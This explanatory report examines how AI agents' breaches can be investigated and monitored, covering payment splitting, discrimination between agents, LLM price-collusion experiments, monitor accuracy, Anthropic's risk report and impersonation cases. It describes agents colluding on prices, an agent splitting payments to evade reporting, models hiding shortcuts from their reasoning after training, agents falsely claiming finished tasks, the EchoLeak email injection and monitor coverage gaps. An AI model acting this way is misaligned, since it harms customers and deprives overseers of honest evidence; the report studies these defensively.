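Suppose a law requires companies to report any foreign payment over $10,000 and forbids splitting payments to avoid the report. An importer tells its agent to pay a foreign supplier $27,000 as quickly as possible. Earlier payments over $10,000 took two days longer than smaller ones, so the agent sends three payments of $9,000 in one afternoon. Each payment looks lawful by itself, as each of the reseller's ten ticket orders did.

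The reviewer has to work out which payments to consider together, and a log of 1,000 payments contains about 166 million possible groups of three. Even with unlimited time to check them all, she couldn't tell which were breaches, because three payments of $9,000 for three separate deliveries look exactly the same as one larger payment split into three. The payment records don't show why the agent divided the money.

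Lawmakers can avoid this problem by limiting the total. If the law counted all payments to one supplier within a week as a single payment, a program could add them up and nobody would need to know the agent's purpose. Some companies would have to file unnecessary reports, though that seems a minor drawback. However, such a rule works only for breaches that somebody has anticipated. Jenkins and colleagues argue that accountability requires a definition of a breach, which for agents should include harmful behaviour such as discrimination, as well as security violations and failed tasks.

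### Reasons lost between agents

A large landlord uses two agents to choose tenants. The first summarises the applications, and the second ranks the applicants by how soon they can move in. One applicant uses a wheelchair and asks for a ramp. The first agent writes that she needs three extra weeks, and the second ranks her last because of the delay. The second agent would have given the same ranking to an applicant still tied to another lease, and that would have been lawful, but ranking this applicant last because she needs a ramp may be illegal discrimination.

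The record is complete, because her application is in the first agent's log. But a reviewer who starts from the ranking finds an ordinary reason and has no cause to look further. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important event happened earlier, in a subtask the agent delegated. If the first agent had combined the ramp, a late reference and a holiday into "three extra weeks", even the full record might not show how much each contributed.

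The landlord could have the first agent pass on the whole application, but then the second agent and any after it would receive details of the applicant's disability. Jenkins and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. They suggest, among other things, a layered audit trail. The ranking agent might receive only a reference number, which an investigator could use to open the application. That would help the investigator, but the ranking agent still wouldn't know that the delay was for a ramp.

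### High prices without an agreement

Reid and colleagues point out that some failures arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can cover. Pricing is the best-studied example. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices, but a shop may set a high price on its own and watch what others charge. If four shops' agents all keep their prices high, each agent's log shows only that it saw no reason to lower its price.

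Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether agents reach high prices without being told to. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not communicate, and their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

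The experimenters ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. One set repeatedly stressed the importance of profit and brought the firms close to monopoly profits, which are what a single owner of both firms would earn. Prices were lower with the other set, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues later found that the results also held with GPT-5.2.

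Economists usually measure the outcome like this:

collusion score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0% means competitive profit and 100% means monopoly profit. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used this score for markets with four firms, where high prices should be harder to maintain. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. If three firms charged 2.05, the fourth could raise its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. The agents again could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination. Lee ran each market 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the last 50 rounds.

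| Model used by all four firms | Average price | Collusion score | Agent's notes that mention collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 23% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0.1% |

The last column also covers markets in which the models competed with one another. GPT-5 nano's score is negative because its prices rose so high that many customers stopped buying. Customers were worse off than under a monopoly, even though the firms earned less than they would have by competing.

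In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in smaller markets. With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98%, GPT-5 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 37%. Adding a third firm reduced these scores to 36%, 27% and 19%. In the two-firm markets, five of the six open-source models competed so hard that they earned less than the competitive profit.

Haiku 4.5 therefore scored 19% with three firms in one experiment and 79% with four in the other. This may be because Lee's agents saw the last 20 rounds of prices, while Lee and Park's saw only the previous round's. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that such choices greatly affect prices, which fell most when they hid the rival's price from an agent or replaced its detailed history with a summary. They conclude that a regulator who checks only the model and its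 instructions could miss the cause of high prices.

These experiments use cheaper or older models than the best now available, and real markets are more varied, partly because firms use models from different vendors. When each of Lee's four firms used a different model, the average score was only 2%, although markets split between Gemini and Claude reached 92%. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) examines in theory how two sellers that rely on the same model can end up colluding.

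Lee also cites evidence from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. A study of German petrol stations found that margins rose where both stations in a local market had adopted such software, but not where only one had. An investigator with only one station's complete records could not have made that comparison.

Even with everyone's records, she would have to estimate the competitive price, which is known exactly in a laboratory but not in a real market, and high prices may simply reflect high costs. She would also have to decide whom to pursue. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. Lee and Park warn that market data may show something is wrong without identifying any one agent.

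### When the agent's reasons mislead

An investigator will naturally look first at the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but a model's explanation "has no necessary connection with the truth", as Reed and colleagues put it. Lee's figures show that a simple word search could badly mislead the investigator. DeepSeek's agents wrote about collusion most often although their markets had the lowest prices, while GPT's agents hardly mentioned it and their customers paid the most.

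The written reasoning has some value, because what the agents wrote affected what they charged. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in their experiments, erased an agent's notes and inserted a plan to avoid a price war. The agent then raised its price by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup. When the inserted plan was to undercut the rival, the agent lowered its price by a similar amount. Erasing the notes may account for part of these changes.

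An agent can also give an accurate account of its reasoning and still act harmfully. Lee and Park compared the influences that agents named in their reasoning with those that statistical tests found in their prices. GPT-5 was the most accurate model, but it still priced above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 charged the most and described its cooperative intentions. It was less accurate about which rivals it responded to, though the tests may have had little to detect if its prices hardly moved. Lee and Park conclude that regulators must examine the prices themselves.

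Training can make written reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in openly discussed shortcuts therefore did not prove that the model was taking fewer of them.

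Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which such penalties also led models to hide undesirable behaviour. A company that retrained its agent whenever the reasoning mentioned a breach could lose its best evidence of breaches while they continued.

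### Reconstructing what happened

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that an investigator needs. Here is what they might include in the landlord's case:

| Evidence | In the landlord's case | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The application, the summary, the ranking, and both agents' instructions and written reasoning | The landlord and the companies that supply the agents |
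| System documentation and access | The exact model version, its settings and recent changes, and a way to run it again | The model's provider and the company that built the agents |
| Information about tools | What the booking calendar showed and which functions the agents could use | Mostly the agents' suppliers, though the landlord knows what access it gave them |

EchoLeak was a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices did not explain why the assistant obeyed. It may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or recognised that they were not the user's and followed them anyway. Without the logs and the model's reasoning, outsiders could not tell which, or judge whether the repair was adequate.

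An investigator with access to the system could run a test that is impossible with human staff. They could run the landlord's two agents 100 times with the original application and 100 times with the mention of the ramp removed. If the applicant ranked last in most of the first runs and few of the second, the ramp almost certainly affected the ranking, regardless of the reason recorded in the log. But the investigator would need the same model version and the companies' cooperation.

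Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep full logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation begins. In 2025, Anthropic kept logs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. But a company has no reason to keep a log longer if it hasn't noticed anything wrong, which is a problem for the breaches described here. Incident analysis in AI safety is also still at an early stage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

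### The case that software is easier to investigate

Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, argues in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code* that software makes collusion easier to detect. He says the paper trail "multiplies" when conduct moves into software, because every automated bid, query to a pricing model and change of settings leaves a record.

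More people can also report collusion when it involves pricing software, because engineers, data scientists and account managers all work on it, while a traditional cartel might be known to only a few executives. In January 2026, the department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million for information about bid-rigging in online car auctions.

This is persuasive when people made an agreement, and sometimes when only the agents did. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated market in which models from every major developer could use an optional chat channel. They used it to form cartels without being told to collude. One agent proposed in plain words that everyone ask for 63 in the next round, and a reviewer would need only that message to identify the collusion.

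The importer's case also partly supports Glad, because the agent's plan may well include the two-day delay, while a human bookkeeper might never write down why he split a payment. But more records don't help much when the law requires proof of an agreement and the agents never made one. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, investigators could read every word the agents wrote and find that two agents had separately decided not to start a price war.

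### When nobody intended the result

The main US law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires a meeting of minds. Glad says that cases about shared pricing software depend on whether the competitors agreed with each other. Courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged such an agreement, while a similar case against the software company Yardi survived a motion to dismiss.

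Glad proposes looking for intent in what people knew when they chose to give an AI system data and follow its output. If two companies give the same model confidential data, each knowing that this will shape the other's prices, they can hardly blame the model. This approach works well for companies that share data knowingly, but not for the merchants Fish and colleagues describe, who act separately and in good faith. A cautious merchant might even ask the model whether it would collude, and ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked it in 2024.

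In one run reported by Bichler and colleagues, an AI agent competed with a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. The agent matched each increase, and by round 21 both charged the highest price allowed, even though the simple program could not have agreed to anything. The researchers avoid the word "collusion" for their results because of its legal meaning.

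Regulators can restrict the flow of information without proving intent. In November 2025, the Justice Department reached a civil settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under the settlement, RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old and must accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms limit what competitors can learn from one another's confidential data. But many shops' prices are public, and the agents in these experiments needed to see only their rivals' prices.

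Another option is to judge a company by what it should have foreseen. Reed and colleagues cite the argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. That seems too generous to companies once an error is well known. After several published experiments, a shop that gives its agent every rival's price history can foresee high prices without understanding the model. The importer may not have intended its agent's first split payment, but if its accountant notices the three payments and leaves the agent's instructions unchanged, the company will find it much harder to call the next split payment an accident.

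## Can AI systems do the monitoring instead?

A program that adds up every payment would notice the three payments that the importer's accountant may miss. An automated monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reads agents' actions and flags suspected breaches. It can check actions as fast as an agent takes them, without slowing down over time. In Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Monitors are most reliable for rules that a program can test exactly, and make many more mistakes with rules that need judgement. Somebody also still has to deal with the alerts.

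In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed real-time monitoring of agents, alongside agent identifiers and activity logs. They expected software to do most of the monitoring because agents act so quickly and at such a large scale. The company that runs an agent is in the best position to monitor it because the company sees more of the agent's activity than a platform does.

### Turning a rule into a test

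Suppose the importer puts a monitor between its agent and the bank. The monitor reads the amount, recipient and time of each payment before the bank receives it. A compliance officer has turned the law on split payments into a test that adds up all payments to one supplier over seven days and compares the total with $10,000.

The monitor lets the agent's first $9,000 payment through. The second payment would bring the total to $18,000, so the monitor pauses it and prompts the officer to say whether the two payments are for separate deliveries. She releases the money if they are and files the report if they aren't. The monitor stores the payment, the version of the test, her decision and her name, so that an investigator can later see who allowed what.

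A pause makes sense here because some split payments are lawful and a short delay does little harm. A payment to a company under sanctions would justify a block. If the agent were only drafting letters to suppliers, the monitor could let it keep working while sending doubtful drafts to a person. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could ask for a human review when a monitor has stopped their agents.

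A monitor can also combine information about several agents. Chan and colleagues give the example of one that raises a flag when different sellers' prices move together.

### Rules that need judgement

Chan and colleagues thought real-time monitoring would suit clear rules best, such as usage caps and limits on an agent's tools, because the monitor has to decide immediately. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found support for this. They gave a simulated flight-booking agent 20 rules and turned 16 of them into fixed tests, such as whether it quoted prices only in US dollars. The other four needed judgement, including one on whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking.

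Mishra and colleagues compared an AI judge with people on those four rules. The judge reported a breach in 77% of cases and the people in 20%. The judge missed four of the breaches that people found, but it raised 121 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its alerts were correct. Mishra and colleagues then rescored their results with fixed tests for all 20 rules. A company could similarly define confirmation as a click on a particular button, but it would then treat a customer who clearly agreed in writing as not having confirmed.

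Fairness is harder for a monitor to check. Any one of the hiring agent's rejections might be reasonable, so the monitor would have to compare rejection rates between groups. To do that for single parents, it would need data on which applicants are single parents, and the employer may have good reasons not to ask. Somebody would also have to decide how large a difference is unacceptable.

Sometimes the rule is clear but the monitor lacks a necessary fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look valid and have the user's approval but break a company's rules because of facts the agent can't see. For example, the importer's agent might send a confidential price list to a contact who joined a competitor last week. Wu and Gong built a system that checks each proposed action against the organisation's data, works out what the action would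 change, and allows it, blocks it or asks for clarification. It can catch this violation only if somebody has recorded the contact's new job and given the monitor access to that record.

### A million actions and ten breaches

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose a bank's agents take a million actions, of which ten are breaches. The monitor catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

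real alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. At one minute each, a reviewer needs 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to check roughly 10,000 alerts and find nine or ten breaches. Checking alerts is still much better than random sampling, because 10,000 randomly chosen actions would contain, on average, 0.1 breaches. But a reviewer who has dismissed a thousand false alarms may well dismiss a real one too. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones.

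Half the alerts would be real only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than about one compliant action in 100,000. By the rule for clean reviews described earlier, the bank would need to test about 300,000 compliant actions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

It is usually easier to add a closer check or narrow the rule. In the table, the closer check covers only the actions the monitor flagged, and it still flags 90% of the real breaches and 1% of the false alarms among them. Under the narrower rule, the original monitor covers only the 10,000 actions that are foreign payments, which are assumed to include all ten breaches.

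| Design | Real breaches flagged | False alarms | Review time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor for everything | 9.5 | 10,000 | 167 hours |
| The same monitor and a closer check | 8.6 | 100 | Under 2 hours |
| One monitor for foreign payments only | 9.5 | 100 | Under 2 hours |

The closer check misses about one more breach, and it works this well only if it rarely repeats the monitor's mistakes. If it confirms half of the monitor's false alarms, the reviewer still has 5,000 of them to read. The narrower rule would miss any breach that did not involve a foreign payment.

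Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, after the company's models got into other organisations' systems during tests, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. People spending one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours.

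The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### How well monitors do in tests

A monitor's catch rate can be misleading without its false-alarm rate. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and asked an AI model to find them. When the model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of fault. These faults did not change the reply, so the model saw the same text as in the correct runs. It could not detect the faults, and it flagged the correct runs just as often.

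When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it found every fault of those four types and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would mean 36,000 false alarms in a million actions. The faults were created by a script, and real breaches may be less clear-cut.

Results from real use look worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares an AI judge with human reviewers on transaction agents already in service, and the judge caught about one in five breaches. The paper argues that companies should correct their reported quality for the breaches a judge misses. If a monitor with that success rate finds ten breaches, the company should assume there were about 50.

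Simpler tools can sometimes monitor agents better than an AI model can. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that reported finishing a task when they had not, which happened in 45–48% of failures in some simulated customer-service settings. For the same amount of human review, classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these false reports as the best AI judge. They were also about 3,300 times faster, so they are well suited to a first scan of every action.

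AI can also look for breaches before customers encounter them. Mishra and colleagues trained a small model to pose as a customer and test the booking agent. The model led the agent to break about 11 of the 20 rules, while a fixed set of test conversations exposed only one. A company could correct those faults before deploying the agent, so the monitor would have fewer breaches to catch.

### When the monitor shares the agent's blind spots

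A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. If the hiring agent's model treats a two-day deadline as an ordinary business requirement, another copy of that model may not flag the rejections. The same objection applies to Anthropic's use of Claude to review Claude's transcripts.

Mohammadi's experiment suggests that some blind spots have a simpler cause, because the same model went from detecting none of those types of fault to detecting all of them once it checked each step. For the remaining blind spots, the company can use another developer's model or add fixed tests, as Anthropic did with its scan for web addresses.

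It also needs to find out what the monitor misses. People discover false alarms when they check flagged actions, but nobody checks the actions that the monitor lets through. Planting known breaches in the monitor's input, as Reid and colleagues suggest for human reviewers, would test this much faster than sampling.

### The cost of monitoring and storing logs

Using one AI model to monitor another can be expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations at first added 23% to the cost of computing a model's answers. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on what the first flagged. Two-stage monitoring therefore saves money as well as reviewers' time.

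Storage is a separate expense. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to keep every model call, reasoning step and message between agents. They recommend recording less overall and monitoring high-stakes work more heavily. For example, an agent that checks loan applications would get more attention than one that summarises meetings. But a company must decide what to keep before it knows what a later investigation will need.

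*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a partial solution. An AI model reads each record once and writes a short factual account of what the agent did, without knowing which rules will be checked. Another model then checks the account against each new rule. For eight rules, this took about a fifth as much computing as rereading the full records each time, but for a single rule it took slightly more.

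Checking the short accounts was sometimes more accurate too. One rule forbade agents to email anyone whose address the user had not mentioned. Given one record that broke this rule and one that didn't, the checking model rated the one that broke it as more suspicious 84% of the time when it read the short accounts, and 59% when it read the full records. Guessing would give 50%. But the method did badly on rules about the content of messages, and some accounts left out evidence from long tool outputs, which a company could not recover if it had deleted the full records to save space.

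### Surveillance of users

An agent that handles a person's email, shopping and payslips produces a detailed record of their life. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people, because much of their activity passes through a few companies. They also warn that companies or governments could abuse this.

They reply that monitoring doesn't require storage. A filter can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone keeping the conversation. In 2024, some cloud companies already offered business customers a service without logs if automated abuse checks stayed on, though Google's version still kept records for 72 hours.

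But if nobody keeps a record, a user whose agent the monitor wrongly blocked has little evidence for an appeal, and an investigator cannot trace a breach that the monitor missed. Chan and colleagues would therefore also control who can read any logs that are kept. A regulator might normally see only totals, or records without names. To see a particular user's records, it would have to show a compelling need, get approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. This stops officials from casually inspecting users' records, but the company that runs the agent can still see everything.

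### Relying on the company's own monitor

A regulator that cannot watch agents itself has to trust monitors run by the companies it regulates. The best evidence on how far outsiders can trust such monitors comes from METR's review of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers monitors that read records of its agents' actions afterwards and classifiers that block some actions. The report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low.

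Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence would lead an outsider to believe.

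The reviewers' own access was limited to Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, but its access also depended on Anthropic's consent. METR saw extensive internal data, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

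Several of Anthropic's known monitoring failures were gaps in coverage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists another disclosure, about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's July search for break-ins also missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material to share with METR.

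Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these gaps, but a monitor that isn't running raises no alarm, so a regulator would have to ask what share of agents' actions the monitor checked, as well as how often it was wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet audit companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the companies don't make standardised claims that can be cleanly verified. Auditing monitors for ordinary rules is more promising. A regulator could give the importer's monitor a thousand payments, including 50 that the regulator knew were unlawful, and count the mistakes.

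The ticket reseller has no reason to run a monitor, so the concert site would have to run its own. That monitor could easily keep up with the orders, but it would have to detect that none of the ten customers was at the keyboard.

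## In what ways can software reproduce a person's account identity?

A monitor that could detect software among the concert site's customers would find a lot of it, much of it harmless. A fan may have asked an AI assistant to buy her two seats. The reseller's agent may also be logged in as a customer who never asked for tickets to this show. In both cases, the software appears to be the account holder. How the site should respond depends on what the software has reproduced and whether the account holder agreed.

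| What the software reproduces | What the platform sees | Who appears responsible | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's open session, with her consent | Her usual device, login and connection | The user, in most cases rightly | The platform's records, which mix her clicks with the agent's; the agent's activity log, if anyone kept one |
| An account, after a takeover | A valid login, perhaps after a password reset | The account holder, wrongly | The reset request, new contact details, a change of device |
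| A profile, copied to another site without consent | A new member with a plausible name, photo and career | The person copied, who may not use the site | The registration details on one site and the original profile on the other |
| Someone's writing, voice or face, usually without consent | A message or call that seems to come from that person | The person imitated | The text or recording, and the account or number it came from |
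| A trusted agent's access, after a hijacking | An approved tool doing a familiar kind of work | The agent's owner, or the employee it was working for | Internal logs of what the agent received and did |

### An agent in its user's own browser

An AI assistant in a browser can use any page its user has open. If a fan is logged in to a concert ticket site, the assistant can choose her seats and pay with her saved card. The site receives the requests from her laptop, in her session, and records that she bought two tickets.

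That record names the right person, because she asked for the tickets. But suppose the assistant also accepts a $40 insurance policy she didn't ask for. She complains that she never agreed to it, but the site's records show that the box was ticked from her account. Only the assistant's activity log could show who ticked it, and the site doesn't have that log. For the same reason, a dishonest customer who regrets a purchase could blame an assistant he never used.

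The reseller's ten customers also gave their access willingly, though most had not agreed to the purchases that followed. The customers differ from the fan in their private agreements, which the site never sees. The next section covers the separate question of whether the fan's assistant may lawfully use her login.

### The Instagram takeovers

In a takeover, an intruder gains control of a real account along with its history, contacts and reputation. In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, it was supposed to help people with account problems and get impersonators removed. Within weeks, hackers were using it to take over other people's Instagram accounts.

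Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Meta notified at least 20,225 people of the account takeovers. These began around 17 April and continued until early June, an average of more than 400 a day. They affected accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, traces the takeovers to a failure in email verification during password resets. In its breach notice, Meta says the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, which did not check that the email address in a reset request belonged to the account. If Meta is right, a fixed check comparing that address with the one on the account would have stopped all of the takeovers, no matter how easily people could persuade the assistant.

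The intruder now appeared to the rest of Instagram as the account holder, and could read private messages and post under the owner's name. Anyone who complained about a post would have complained about the owner. Meta could evidently identify the affected accounts, but said it was "unaware" of what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed.

Even the owner may not recognise a takeover at first. Tangermann quotes Jane Wong, a former Meta researcher who found her password had changed. She could not tell whether somebody was attacking her or Meta's account system had a glitch.

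People carried out these takeovers, and the AI assistant belonged to Meta, the company they were attacking. The case is therefore better evidence of what can happen when a company lets software verify people's identities than of AI agents stealing accounts. Meta has since switched the assistant off and removed its ability to reset accounts.

### Copying a profile to another site

Copying a profile leaves the original account untouched. Researchers showed that this could work when they built a LinkedIn profile by hand for the security expert Marcus Ranum, using information from the public web. One of his immediate family members sent the profile a contact request.

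In *All Your Contacts Are Belong to Us* (2009), Bilge, Strufe and colleagues tested whether software could copy many people's profiles. Their program collected public profiles, matched people across two networks, created the copies and sent requests to those people's contacts. Everyone whose profile they copied had agreed to it, but the contacts learned about the experiment only afterwards.

The researchers first copied the profiles of five Facebook users within Facebook and sent friend requests from the copies to 705 of the users' friends. Each request appeared to come from someone already on the recipient's friends list. More than 60% of recipients accepted for each copied profile, and 90% did for one of them. When the program contacted the same people from five invented profiles, acceptance stayed below 30% for four and reached 40% for the fifth.

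Next, they copied the profiles of five users of XING, a business network popular in German-speaking countries, to LinkedIn. The program found 78 of the users' 443 XING contacts on LinkedIn and sent each a request. Of these, 44 (56%) accepted.

The acceptance rate for requests from profiles copied to a new site was no higher than on Facebook, although Bilge and colleagues expected copying between sites to be especially effective because the person has no other profile on the new site to arouse suspicion. But 78 requests are too few to tell whether they were right (the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 45% and 67%), and people may treat business contacts differently from friends.

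The clearer advantage of copying a profile to a different site is that the copy is harder to detect. Facebook could compare a copy on its own site with the original, but on LinkedIn a profile copied from Facebook just looks like a new member. The person being impersonated, who is most likely to recognise the fraud, has no LinkedIn account.

Some contacts became suspicious, and four wrote to the real people to warn them that something strange might be happening. But most of those who grew suspicious sent their warnings after accepting the request, when the copy could already see their private information. Other contacts chatted with the copies as if they were the real people. The real people knew about the experiment and did not react to the warnings immediately, so a copy might not last as long outside an experiment.

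The researchers also sent the new contacts a message with an odd-looking link. About half clicked on it, whether it came from a copied profile or an invented one. A familiar name therefore helped a profile get accepted but seemed to make no difference to whether people clicked. That second comparison is less certain, because people who accept strangers are probably more trusting. About 45% of recipients had clicked within 20 hours, so removing a fake profile after a day would have prevented few of the clicks.

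Bilge and colleagues suggest showing the recipient of a contact request where it came from and when the sender's profile was created. On Facebook, an old friend's profile would look suspicious if it were only two days old. The date would help less on LinkedIn, where a new profile may belong to someone who has just joined.

These results are 17 years old and are based on ten copied profiles. Users may have become more careful since then, but the software has also become more capable. In 2009 it sent contact requests without any explanation.

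### Imitating how someone writes or sounds

A language model can write to each contact in a suitable tone and answer the replies, but it is less certain to sound like one particular person. In *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models a few writing samples from each of more than 400 people and had each model produce over 40,000 imitations. They evaluated the imitations with several automated measures, including authorship tests and AI-text detectors. The models came fairly close to people's styles in news articles and emails, but struggled with informal writing on blogs and forums.

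This is not very reassuring for a company, because a false request to change a supplier's bank details would probably arrive as a short business email, the kind of writing with the least personal style for an imitator to get wrong. The test also used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better on blogs and forums too.

By 2025, software could clone a person's voice convincingly. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played listeners recordings of real and AI-generated voices. Listeners thought a clone and the real voice belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They identified an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

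A colleague or relative might be better at spotting a fake voice than listeners who don't know the speaker. But the listeners in an experiment like this know that some voices may be fake, while someone answering the phone at work gets no warning.

For an investigator, where a message came from is usually better evidence than how it sounds. A payment request in the finance director's style is suspicious if it comes from a new address. If somebody has taken over her real account and sends the request from there, the address makes the imitation more convincing, and she has to show that she did not write it. A director who did write such a request could claim that somebody had imitated her, and a detector that is often wrong would not settle whether she was telling the truth.

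### The hijacked tool at Binance

An intruder who controls a trusted tool has less need to imitate anyone. In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's own report:

- June: An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a developer tool that contained malicious software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials.
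- September: A false recruiter approached another engineer. After several interviews, he received a coding test that also contained malicious software.
- 20 October: The attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- 29 October: They used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

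Binance responded properly in June, but by then the attackers knew what the first engineer did and whom he worked with. An employee's job and colleagues are harder to change than a password, which a company can replace in minutes.

Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the new element was the victim's AI. Of the other steps, he said, "None of it required a model". The fake interviews included a video call with the supposed chief executive, and if Segal is right, this needed only a person in front of a camera. Segal's company sells a system that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, so he has some interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but his point about the AI tool does not obviously help him sell it.

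The tool's role in the theft is hard to judge, because Segal says only that the attackers used it "as part of" reaching the two developers' computers. Such a tool is useful to an intruder because of the access its owner has given it. Other systems in the company may treat the tool's requests as routine, and their logs may show only an approved tool working for an approved employee, so an investigator who relied on those logs alone would suspect the employee.

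Binance held nearly all the evidence and published its account five days after the theft. That was enough to trace the attackers' route through the employees' computers, but not to identify the attackers. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

The people whose identities an intruder uses are also witnesses, but they may have reasons to stay quiet. The Jerusalem Post quotes Segal as saying that an engineer who suspects a fake interview can report it only by admitting that he was looking for another job. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward, which would require little of them.

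### Seven journalists who did not exist

An account can also use an invented persona instead of copying a real person. Also in October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign it called "Bogus Bylines". One of the campaign's invented journalists was "Ervin B. Hoskins". *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper published his column on the consequences of the war with Iran, and that Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor carried similar articles under his name.

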